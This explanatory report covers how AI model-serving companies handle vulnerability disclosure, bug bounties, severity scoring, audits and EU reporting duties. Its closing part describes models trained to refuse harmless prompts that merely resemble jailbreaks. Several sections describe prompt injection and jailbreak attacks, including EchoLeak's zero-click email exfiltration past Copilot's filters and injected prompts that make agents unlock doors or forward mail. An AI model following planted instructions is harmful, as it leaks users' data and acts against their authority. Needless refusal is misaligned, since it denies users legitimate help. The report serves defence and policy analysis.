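# Vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties and third-party security audits at companies that serve AI models

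## What do model-serving companies have to protect, and who checks them from outside?

A model-serving company runs AI models, which it may or may not have trained, on its own or rented computers and sells access to them through an app or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). Like any business that keeps other people's data on machines connected to the internet, it has security flaws it doesn't know about, and its customers can't inspect its systems to find them. Outsiders who find a flaw can report it through a vulnerability disclosure programme or a bug bounty, sometimes for money. The company can also hire independent people to attack its systems or examine its security controls, and then show customers the results. The value of these checks depends on what could be lost, which is easiest to see by following one request through the system.

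### The path of one request

When an insurer's claims software sends a policyholder's letter to a hosted model for a summary, it attaches an API key, a long secret string that identifies the insurer's account. The servers treat anyone with the key as the insurer, so a thief can run up the bill and may be able to fetch files that the insurer has stored with the service. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) cites decoy servers run by the firm Pillar Security, which recorded about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days, with nine minutes from credential to first exploitation. Attackers can also take something a company wants to keep without breaking in, by signing up for accounts. Lee recounts a disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that three Chinese AI companies had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to collect Claude's reasoning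 as training data.

Many requests then pass through a gateway, software that enforces usage limits and forwards each request to the right model. Customers also run gateways to reach several providers through one address. A gateway handles every prompt sent through it and often stores keys, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. In March 2026, by Lee's account, attackers planted a credential stealer in builds of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, and of the security scanner Trivy, and stole secrets for AWS and GitHub accounts. Keys can also leak by accident. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives the example of a web server that mistakenly exposes a configuration file listing an organisation's model providers and API keys.

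At least at Anthropic, two kinds of server sit behind the gateway. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes an API server, which turns the prompt into tokens (the word fragments that a model operates on) and runs most of the surrounding logic, and an inference server, which runs the model itself on specialised chips. Both need the prompt in readable form at some point. Serving software also keeps intermediate results for text that the model has already read, called the "KV cache", to avoid computing them twice. Lee lists leakage of this cache from one customer to another among the attacks on serving infrastructure. Cohere's *Security Model* warns that the owner of the physical machine can ordinarily read anything in its memory. Cohere's remedy is confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts memory and the software receives decryption keys only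 after its identity has been verified. Anthropic described its own design along these lines as early research.

Only the inference server receives the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how to protect weights in a report for the research organisation RAND. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, says they counted 38 distinct attack vectors, with attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to nation states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes an example theft in which an intruder takes over the model owner's administrator account on AWS, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits an access policy, and has the key service decrypt them. An outside researcher with an ordinary API key would probably never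 reach that policy.

The company may keep some data after it sends the reply to the insurer. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as it stood in early December 2026, states that the company does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except for its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for which it requires 30 days' retention. Batch jobs stay for 29 days, and uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. A customer can negotiate "zero data retention", but this does not cover flagged content, legal holds or anything that a third-party integration processes. A company may therefore store some of a customer's data and not the rest.

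If the insurer gives the model tools to look up policies, read a shared mailbox and send replies, the model becomes an agent that reads text from strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone sends an email containing instructions for the model. If the model follows them, the sender controls a program that has the insurer's permissions, without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

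All of these steps depend on suppliers. Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, customers give the company general authorisation to use outside subprocessors. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it requires vendors that store or host its data to undergo independent security audits. The insurer also relies on those audits, mostly without seeing them. Staff are a risk at every company in the chain. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to systems built on language models, includes insiders who read sensitive data or alter a model's parameters, and missing or falsified logs, which can hide who did it.

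### Who runs the servers

The insurer could have bought the same model from a cloud platform. Amazon's Bedrock service resells models from several developers, and AWS's *Data protection* explains that Amazon copies each developer's model and serving software into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates, so the developer has no access to the logs, prompts or replies. If one Bedrock customer could read another's prompts, Amazon would have to find the cause. A researcher who reported the problem to the model's developer would be contacting a company that couldn't investigate it. The company responsible for the data can vary even for the same model. Anthropic lists itself as the data processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry and for one of the two versions on Google Cloud. The cloud provider is the processor for the other Google version and for Bedrock.

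Other companies host open-weight models, which nobody needs to steal because the developers publish the weights for anyone to download. (A customer's fine-tuned version may still need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever adapted a model may count as its owner, with a secret of their own to keep.) The weaknesses tend to be in the serving software, much of which is built for trusted networks. *InferD* (2026) gives two examples. Ollama, a popular program for running models, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but its documented set-up for several users opens it to the whole network. Ray, a system for spreading work over many machines, deliberately has no login on its dashboard because operators are expected to put it behind a firewall, but they often don't. *InferD* cites a survey of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services that found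 authentication and encryption widely absent. The survey shows how exposed the software is when nobody takes responsibility for isolating it, but not how common this is among commercial hosts, since many of the servers presumably belong to hobbyists or careless internal teams. On an open server, a stranger can use the expensive chips for free and can copy or poison the model, and *Securing the AI Agent* adds that some workflow tools let the stranger run any code on the host.

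### Four ways to bring outsiders in

A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) is a public channel for reporting flaws, with rules but no payment. A bug bounty pays for valid reports and may be public or invitation-only. Both normally expect coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed deadline.

Organisations commission penetration tests, which *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines as attempts to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The client and the testers settle the terms first. The British government's guide *Penetration testing* tells public bodies to agree the dates and whether a supplier has given permission to test its systems. That permission matters a good deal for a company that runs on rented computers.

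The audits that matter to most customers examine controls, such as who can reach production systems, how the company removes departing employees' access, and whether anyone reviews the logs. They usually end in a SOC 2 Type II report (an accountant's opinion on whether controls worked over several months) or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an accredited body's finding that the company's security management meets the international standard).

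| | Who looks | At what, and when | With what access | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDP | Anyone | Systems in the published scope, at any time | What the public or a customer has | Nobody pays the finder | The company; the public if someone publishes |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules, or invited researchers | Systems in scope, while the programme runs | Mostly a customer's, sometimes test accounts | The company, per valid report | The company; publication often needs its consent |
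| Penetration test | A hired team | Agreed systems, over days or weeks | Whatever the contract grants | The company, by contract | The company; customers may get a summary |
| Audit | An accountant or certification body | Controls and records, usually yearly | Internal documents, staff, samples of evidence | The company, by contract | Customers, often under a confidentiality agreement |

Large companies combine several of these methods. Anthropic has a disclosure policy with a reporting form, and an email address for reporting jailbreaks and other safety issues. It offers bounties through HackerOne for security flaws and for weaknesses in its safety classifiers. It also uses independent assessors and makes their attestations available to customers.

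Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) without a bounty, and 21 vendors offered only a contact address. The remaining 36% had no public reporting channel. Among companies that provide models, only 8% lacked one. The sample came from product lists by the research firm Gartner, whose readers are corporate buyers, so I expect small hosts of open-weight models to do worse, though the study did not measure this.

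### Where the reporting rules came from

ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), usually cited as ISO/IEC 29147, covers receiving vulnerability reports and publishing advice on fixes. Its first edition appeared in 2014, before the model-serving industry existed. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers investigating and ranking reports, then developing and deploying remedies. Both standards are voluntary. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2024, but the catalogue of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists a decision to revise it, dated 26 September 2025. The catalogue also gives the draft's scope, which extends beyond vendors to "anyone who practices vulnerability disclosure".

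Researchers asked early on whether these habits would carry over to machine learning. In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto wanted to apply them more or less directly, partly because too many organisations adopting the technology did not know that it could be attacked. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected a worse fit. It argued that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly and reduce performance, so vendors may leave systems vulnerable. It also argued that a flaw may exist only in one user's tailored model, and that working exploits tend to be brittle. The point about patches has held up. The one about tailored models applies less to a hosted service, since most customers call the same model, and the Microsoft case below shows that the brittleness of exploits is no longer very reassuring.

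On 11 April 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced its first public bug bounty, run through the platform Bugcrowd, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, counted 14 accepted vulnerabilities and more than 500 sign-ups within about a day. The programme covered flaws in login and authorisation, payments, the API and plug-ins, but not incorrect or malicious content from the model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) quoted OpenAI's view that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program".

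### Security flaws and unwanted behaviour

OpenAI was making a distinction that most of the industry still makes in some form. ISO/IEC 29147, which ANSI, the American standards body, adopted in 2019, defines a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions that "violates an implicit or explicit security policy". In a plain example from the month before the bounty opened, OpenAI temporarily shut down ChatGPT after users found a bug that showed them other people's chat information, SC Magazine reported. Exposing one customer's data to another is a vulnerability whether or not the product contains a language model.

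A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should refuse. If the output is only rude language, the company would still prefer to prevent it, but the user has not seen anyone else's data or gained new permissions, and there may be no line of code to fix.

Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and mail, send private data to an attacker. The attacker had no account, and the victim did not have to click anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and its link filter. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that in attacks of this kind, planted instructions lead the model to fetch private data and put it in a web address, and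 a request to that address sends the data to the attacker's server. Willison considers any system exposed if it combines private data, text from untrusted sources and some way to send information out. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June. The flaw is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Piao and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether AI flaws are a special kind of vulnerability. Some people think they are, because they exploit rules that a model inferred from data rather than instructions that a programmer wrote. Others think only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whatever it exploits. The second view seems plainly right for EchoLeak, which exposed victims' documents just as a conventional software flaw would have. It is less helpful for a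 jailbreak that extracts dangerous instructions, which may cause serious harm without involving any customer's data or account.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security bug bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The safety programme accepts prompt injections that make a victim's agent leak data, if they work at least half the time, and the security programme accepts flaws that give users access beyond their permissions. Neither programme accepts general jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them. The two teams triage submissions together and may move a report from one programme to the other.

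## What happens to a security report after an AI company receives it?

Suppose the file storage that comes with a hosted model has a security flaw. When a customer's program requests a stored file, the server checks that the API key is valid but not that the file belongs to the key's owner. Anyone with an ordinary account and the right file ID could then read another customer's files, such as an insurer's letters to policyholders. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has this flaw, but its bounty rules show what would happen to a report of it. Anthropic published these rules on 7 May 2026 for its programme on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies.

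### Finding the right address

Many companies put a text file called security.txt at a standard location on their website to tell researchers how to contact the security team. RFC 9116, an internet standard from 2022, requires the file to contain a contact and an expiry date. A June 2026 copy of Anthropic's file links to a HackerOne submission form and the disclosure policy, and gives an expiry date of 31 December 2026.

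The expiry date helps readers spot an outdated copy of the file. FireBounty, a directory of disclosure policies, lists an older copy with a different form and an expiry date at the end of 2025. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed its separate unpaid disclosure programme and directed all new reports to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

Piao and colleagues looked for the 264 vendors' reporting channels in security.txt files, on the main bounty platforms and through web searches, and then checked the companies' own sites. They counted each company once, under its most central product. They found 168 policies, which they divided by subject (scope, rewards, response times and so on) to compare them. Because they worked from published documents, their figures can't show whether companies do what they promise.

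About a quarter of the 96 vendors without a channel had a security statement or a "trust centre", a web page describing the company's security practices, but 27% of all vendors had neither a channel nor any public security information. Ten vendors ran private programmes open only to invited researchers. Data-science platforms were the most likely to lack a channel, at 68%. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find such products harder to reach and exploit than a public app or model.

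A researcher in Europe who can't find a company's reporting channel can go to a national coordinator. Under NIS2, the European Union's directive on the security of networks and information systems, each member state should name a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) for this role. The coordinator finds the right company, helps the person reporting, and negotiates when to publish. The directive's introductory recitals also recommend that providers set up procedures for receiving outside reports, with ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 as guidance.

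### Proving the flaw without reading anyone's files

Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and doesn't pay for a report that its staff can't reproduce. It also forbids attacks on other people's accounts and tells researchers to go no further than they must to prove that a flaw exists. To demonstrate a flaw that exposes other people's files without touching customer data, a researcher usually opens two accounts. She uploads a dummy file from the second account, requests it with the first account's key, and sends Anthropic both the request and the reply. If she finds real data, she must not keep it and must mention it in the report.

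Anthropic requires researchers to register test accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to each request, which should help its staff find the tests in their logs. The company may close reports of theoretical problems and false alarms from scanners or AI tools as "Not Applicable".

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, which only confirms that the report has arrived. For the remaining steps, it promises to act "promptly" and make its best efforts, but sets no deadlines. Many vendors make no commitment on response times at all. Piao and colleagues found one in 65% of the 48 policies that mention AI and in 31% of the other 120. Part of the gap is probably because the second group appears to include most of the 21 vendors that publish little more than an email address. If all 21 are in that group and none makes a commitment, excluding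 them would raise the 31% to about 38%, so most of the gap would remain.

The commitments range from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible". Piao and colleagues review earlier research in which bug hunters complained about slow replies, disputes over severity and limited feedback. They also describe how Boucher and colleagues reported that a single invisible character could disrupt several commercial language systems. Boucher's team received little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

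### Reproduction and duplicates

Triage staff repeat the researcher's steps. If the dummy file comes back, they look for the cause and check whether anyone has already reported the problem. Anthropic pays only for the first report with enough detail to reproduce the problem, so a vague earlier report doesn't rule out payment for a later, usable one.

The company also pays a single bounty for all flaws with the same underlying cause. Suppose the missing ownership check affects downloading, listing and deleting files. The researcher sees three flaws, and Anthropic's rules require her to submit one vulnerability per report unless she needs to chain several to show the damage. But if all three requests pass through the same faulty function, they earn one award. This is reasonable for the company, since its engineers make one repair, but an outsider can't see the code or the queue of earlier reports,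 so she has to trust the company on both decisions.

A company may also close a report as a duplicate because it already plans to fix the flaw. In the May rules, Anthropic warned that it was preparing a broad fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent. It would probably close new reports as duplicates if that project was going to fix the flaws they described, so even the first outsider to find such a flaw could earn nothing.

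### Scoring the flaw

Companies need a way to decide which flaws to repair first. The most common is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, each answer has a numerical weight, and a formula turns the weights into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical. Under version 3.1, which is still widely used, the invented flaw would score as follows.

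| Question | Answer for the invented flaw | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low: change the file ID in a request | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | Low: an ordinary account | 0.62 |
| Must a victim do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Does the damage spread to a system under separate control? | No | Selects the formula |
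| How much confidentiality is lost? | High: whole files | 0.56 |
| Can the attacker alter data? | No | 0 |
| Can the attacker interrupt the service? | No | 0 |

The first four weights measure how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. The last three measure its impact. They combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 0.56, and multiplying that by 6.42 gives 3.60. The sum of the two parts is 6.43, which the standard rounds up to 6.5, a medium score.

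Small changes in judgement can change the score considerably. An assessor may call the attack complex if file IDs are long random strings that an attacker must first obtain, which lowers the score from 6.5 to 5.3. Treating the other customer's storage as a separate system would instead raise it from 6.5 to 7.7. If the attacker can also alter the files, the original 6.5 becomes 8.1. Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaces the question about whether damage spreads with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and to other systems. On the original facts, the flaw scores 7.1 under this version, which makes it high severity rather than medium.

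The base score also leaves out how many customers a flaw affects. A flaw that exposes one customer's files and a flaw that exposes every customer's can both score 6.5, although the second is worse, so a sensible triage team treats the score as a starting point.

Anthropic's rules don't name a severity scale, but some other companies have written their own for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues report that Microsoft publishes a severity table for common flaws in AI systems, and that Google explains how it assesses impact and probability. Google also runs a separate channel for reports of abuse. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models from many developers, tells researchers that its list of eligible categories is not exhaustive. These differences matter more for flaws in a model's behaviour than for the invented flaw, because all nine policies in the study that mentioned unauthorised access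 to data accepted reports of it.

### Repairing a hosted service

The fix may take a few lines of code that make the server check that the file and the key have the same owner before it returns the file. Engineers should also look for the same missing check elsewhere, since the researcher could test only the parts of the system she could reach.

Because Anthropic hosts the service, changing the code on its servers protects the insurer starting with its next request. The insurer doesn't have to do anything or know there was a problem. When customers install the software themselves, they have to apply the maker's patch, which sometimes takes them years.

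The drawback of this speed for the insurer is that it may never learn of the repair. A maker of installed software has to announce a security patch, because customers won't install it otherwise, but the operator of a hosted service has no practical need to announce anything. The insurer can't detect the repair itself, because it can't compare versions and the service looks the same afterward. The repair also doesn't show whether a stranger read the policyholder letters last month. The company can find that out only from its logs, and only if it recorded which key requested which file and kept the records long enough. Searching the logs matters as much to a customer as the repair does, but neither the customer nor the researcher can check that the company did it.

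Some fixes don't reach everyone at once. An agent such as Claude Code runs on the customer's own machine and has to be updated there. When a cloud platform runs its own copy of a developer's serving software, as Amazon does for Bedrock, a fix on the developer's servers doesn't reach that copy until the platform updates it.

Many hosts of open-weight models use the same open-source serving programs, so a flaw in a shared component could affect both Hugging Face and Microsoft, which sells access to open-weight models through its Foundry service. If the invented flaw were in such a component, a report to one host would protect only that host's customers until someone told the component's maintainers and the other hosts. In its old disclosure policy, Anthropic asked researchers to report separately to every affected AI service. It still promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar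 flaws to other organisations. If Anthropic coordinates a repair that a third party makes, it may pay the researcher $100, at its discretion.

### Credit and publication

Once Anthropic has confirmed the flaw, it pays any bounty due and, with the researcher's permission, names her in whatever it publishes. She may also want to publish, since a public write-up often helps a researcher's career more than the money does. Anthropic supports her right to do so but asks her to tell no third party until she has its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving one. The unpaid programme that closed in May promised to confirm a repair strategy "within an established timeline" where applicable, a promise missing from the bounty rules.

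Anthropic gives other organisations much less time before disclosure. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026), published in November, shortens the period before Anthropic discloses flaws it has found in other people's software from 90 days to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the change applies from 2027 and responds to AI making it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. That reasoning applies equally to flaws in Anthropic's own servers, yet the new deadlines don't cover reports that Anthropic receives. This exclusion is partly defensible because an unrepaired hosted service exposes every customer at once and customers can't protect themselves by patching. But this is an argument for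 repairing the flaw quickly, and it has little force once the repair is in place.

A researcher who reaches a deadlock with a company could ask a national CSIRT to mediate. But Anthropic's condition, read literally, also covers CSIRTs because they are third parties. Asking one for help might therefore break the rules she must follow to be protected from legal action.

### Do hosted flaws get CVE numbers?

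A number in the CVE catalogue helps people who run the affected software find out whether they need to act. Only the provider runs a hosted service, and for years the CVE programme excluded flaws in services that only the provider controlled. Its current rules allow entries for these flaws and provide a label for them, "exclusively-hosted-service". The rules recommend a number when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when someone other than the provider has to act or assess the risk, which leaves the provider a good deal of discretion.

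Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install, and Google Cloud adopted a similar policy that November. EchoLeak, which Microsoft rated critical and fixed on its own servers, received a CVE number under this policy. The invented flaw, scored at 6.5 or 7.1, would fall below the threshold at both companies. A customer who finds no entries for a hosted model in the CVE catalogue has therefore learned very little about its security.

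The European Union has its own vulnerability database, run by its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Under NIS2, registration is voluntary and is for flaws that are already public, so the database doesn't close the gap either.

### When must the company tell someone?

European law generally requires a company to notify a regulator only after someone has exploited a flaw or an incident has occurred, not just because a researcher has found a flaw. Two laws set most of the rules, and which one applies depends partly on how customers access the model.

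The first is the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers "products with digital elements". Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms, more than a year before most of its other requirements. The European Commission published guidance on the act's scope in July 2026, which isn't legally binding but shows how the Commission reads the law. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, a product must be software or hardware that users operate on their side, and software that users access remotely normally falls outside the act. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, gives the example of a phone app, which is covered, and says a web application used only through a browser is covered only if it supports a covered product.

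A bare model API is therefore normally outside the act. But the act does cover remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the product's manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed. The act's example is a mobile app that needs access to the manufacturer's API or database. If a company's phone app fetches files through the same faulty server as its developer API, the flaw probably falls under the act because of the app, but it probably wouldn't if only developers' own programs used that server. The insurer's app doesn't make the act cover the model company's servers either, because the insurer neither designed them nor had them designed.

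The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires a company it covers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe incidents, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The company files each report once, through a shared platform that serves the national CSIRTs and ENISA. It must also inform affected users, and the CSIRT may do so if the company is slow.

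A flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if the company has established that a malicious actor used it to cause a security breach. The act's recitals state that flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. The researcher's report therefore doesn't start the 24-hour notification period, but the period does start if the log search shows that a stranger had been downloading policyholder letters. This gives an unscrupulous company a reason not to search its logs thoroughly, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it hadn't.

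NIS2 fits a hosted model more naturally. It applies to cloud computing services, including software and platforms sold as a service, when the provider is at least medium-sized. A model sold through an API or a browser plausibly counts as such a service. The European Union's *Article 23 Reporting obligations* (2022) requires providers to report a "significant incident", meaning one that has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the provider, or considerable damage to others. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies further when a cloud provider's incident is significant. The provider must send its CSIRT or regulator an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. It must tell customers "where appropriate", if the incident is likely to harm the service they receive.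 If a leak never interrupted the service, that wording gives the insurer a weaker right to be told than it might expect.

If the letters contain personal data and someone has read them without permission, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the model company, as the insurer's data processor, to tell the insurer without undue delay. The insurer then normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must also tell the policyholders if the risk to them is high. If the researcher's test accidentally returned a real customer's letter instead of her own dummy file, the company would have to consider whether that was a personal data breach, even if her intentions were honest. If she read only her dummy file and the logs show no other misuse, none of these laws would ordinarily require the company to tell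 the insurer about the exposure. An insurer that wants to know about such cases would need a contract that requires the company to report them.

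## Which flaws do AI companies accept, and why do many exclude jailbreaks?

A missing ownership check on stored files is easy to classify as a flaw because it clearly gives one customer access to another's data. Companies disagree much more about model behavior, such as following a stranger's instructions or answering a question the model should refuse, and some don't consider these flaws.

### What the published policies accept

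Piao and colleagues found 48 vendors whose disclosure policies mention AI flaws and counted how many of the policies accept or exclude each kind. Most policies mention only a few kinds, so the count for each kind is small.

| Kind of flaw | Accept | Exclude | Share that accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model, often by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
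| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Companies are most willing to accept flaws named after the security property they break. The study has six such categories, including data access, authorisation and system integrity, and companies accept these flaws in 29 of the 32 mentions. They are less consistent about flaws named after a technique, and least willing to accept complaints about the model's output.

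Some of this difference comes from wording. If planted text makes an assistant leak a user's emails, a researcher can truthfully report the flaw as either prompt injection or unauthorised access to data. The table suggests that she should lead with unauthorised access.

### Most companies don't mention AI flaws

Piao and colleagues sort all 264 vendors into three profiles. They call 115 "silent", 103 "restrictive" and 46 "proactive", meaning that these 46 say how to report AI flaws. The label "restrictive" is a little misleading, because 96 of the 103 companies have no reporting channel for any kind of flaw. Only seven have a channel and refuse AI reports. One of the seven, the Brazilian bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary.

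A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has patched one that let an attacker use prompt injection to run any code through its agent. Another 49 companies that don't mention AI flaws in their policies take reports through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The submission forms on these platforms now include AI categories, so a researcher can report an AI flaw without knowing whether the company wants the report.

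The proactive companies also vary a good deal. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain what they want reported and often supply testing guides. Another 29 just add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight take reports of AI problems through a form or email address and don't pay for them. OpenAI was in this last group when Piao and colleagues collected their data, before the company opened its Safety Bug Bounty.

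The study also compares the policies with 320 incidents from between 2011 and 2024 that involved 47 of the vendors. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. Security attacks and a lack of capability or robustness together accounted for 29%, and privacy breaches for 11%.

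The database probably exaggerates this mismatch by overstating the share of content problems, since journalists notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a security flaw that a company fixes quietly. Companies also have a reason to exclude content problems from bounties. A bounty pays for information that the company lacks, and every developer already knows that its models sometimes make false statements. Piao and colleagues do not ask vendors to bring content problems into scope, but recommend that vendors track them through dedicated reporting channels and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm.

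### Why companies refuse, and what agents change

Of the vendors in the study that gave reasons for excluding AI flaws, eight said the flaws had no demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said they couldn't reproduce such reports reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. These reasons are easiest to accept for a chatbot that only produces text. Some are much weaker than others for an agent that can send mail, run code or operate a lock, because a bad output can become a bad action.

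Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* use the argument from expected behaviour. They distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which "are often inherent to product features" and call for protections against misuse at scale. For example, a model that writes persuasive letters can also write persuasive scam letters, and engineers can't easily remove only the second ability.

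This argument mostly fails for agents. A model is meant to follow instructions, but a user who asks an agent to summarise her mail has not asked it to forward that mail to a stranger. The company can compare what the agent did with what the user authorised, without a theory of how language models ought to behave. The case is harder when the agent's builder gave it too much access. For a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft excluded flaws in user-created agents with an insecure design. The exclusion is fair because Microsoft can't redesign its customers' agents, but an insurer that builds its own mailbox agent on such terms has to find and fix the design flaws itself.

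Many companies also argue that a jailbreak affects only the person who types it. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives this as one of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its programme. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* similarly excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. The companies have largely accepted that attacks on agents are different, because text planted for an agent to read usually does affect someone else. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of attacks that qualify: an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

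Jailbreaks may also harm people who don't use the service. In *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, Mascellino (2026) reported that a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Anyone attacked with such a tool would be outside the jailbreaker's session and probably not a Claude customer.

Google's rules (2023) excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as finding flaws in open-source software that existing scanners could detect, or answering a harmful question when the answer was already online. This test is sensible, but its result depends on how far the model outperforms the alternatives, so the exclusion covers fewer cases as models improve.

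Triage staff can have trouble reproducing a reported flaw. Brown and Jaycox explain that Google sometimes couldn't repeat a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models respond differently, tuning changes over time, and the same input can produce different replies under identical conditions. When an attack fails, staff can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts.

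An attack that works only occasionally can still be dangerous, because the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a planted email hijacks an agent one time in ten, and the attacker sends it to 20 employees of the same company. The chance that the attack succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and each failure gives someone a chance to notice the attack, so the true figure could well be lower, but the flaw would still be serious.

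OpenAI's requirement that such attacks work at least half the time would exclude the one in the example. Test results near that threshold also depend on chance. An attack that works 60% of the time will produce fewer than five successes in ten attempts about one time in six, and OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how many attempts to make. A firm threshold saves staff from chasing reports they may never reproduce, but better records would help without ruling out rare successes. Microsoft asks researchers for a conversation ID, which they can get by typing a command in the chat and which should help staff find the exact exchange.

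A better reason for excluding jailbreaks is that they have no discrete fix. Brown and Jaycox suggest that any model may have an infinite number of them, and that preventing them all may be infeasible. This also causes problems for a programme that pays only the first person to report a flaw. Engineers can see that two missing ownership checks are one flaw if both go through the same faulty function, but they can't tell as easily whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw.

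Engineers can often fix a flaw in an agent without changing the model. They can make the agent ask before it sends mail, block requests to unknown addresses, or remove a permission it doesn't need. Google's experience suggests that AI reports in general aren't unusually hard to act on. It received more than 140 in the first year of its programme, and about one in six led a product team to make changes, similar to the rate across its other bounties. But the programme's rules excluded jailbreaks, so the figure doesn't show whether jailbreaks can be fixed.

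A jailbreak can at least reveal a weakness in a particular safeguard. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates ordinary safety testing, which measures whether a system produces harmful output, from jailbreak testing, which measures how well its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. If the safeguard is a separate filter around the model, a company can retrain the filter and test it again. The paper also notes that some developers may make a system resistant by training it to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, even when the request is harmless. A company that responded to a report this way could close it while making its product worse for ordinary users.

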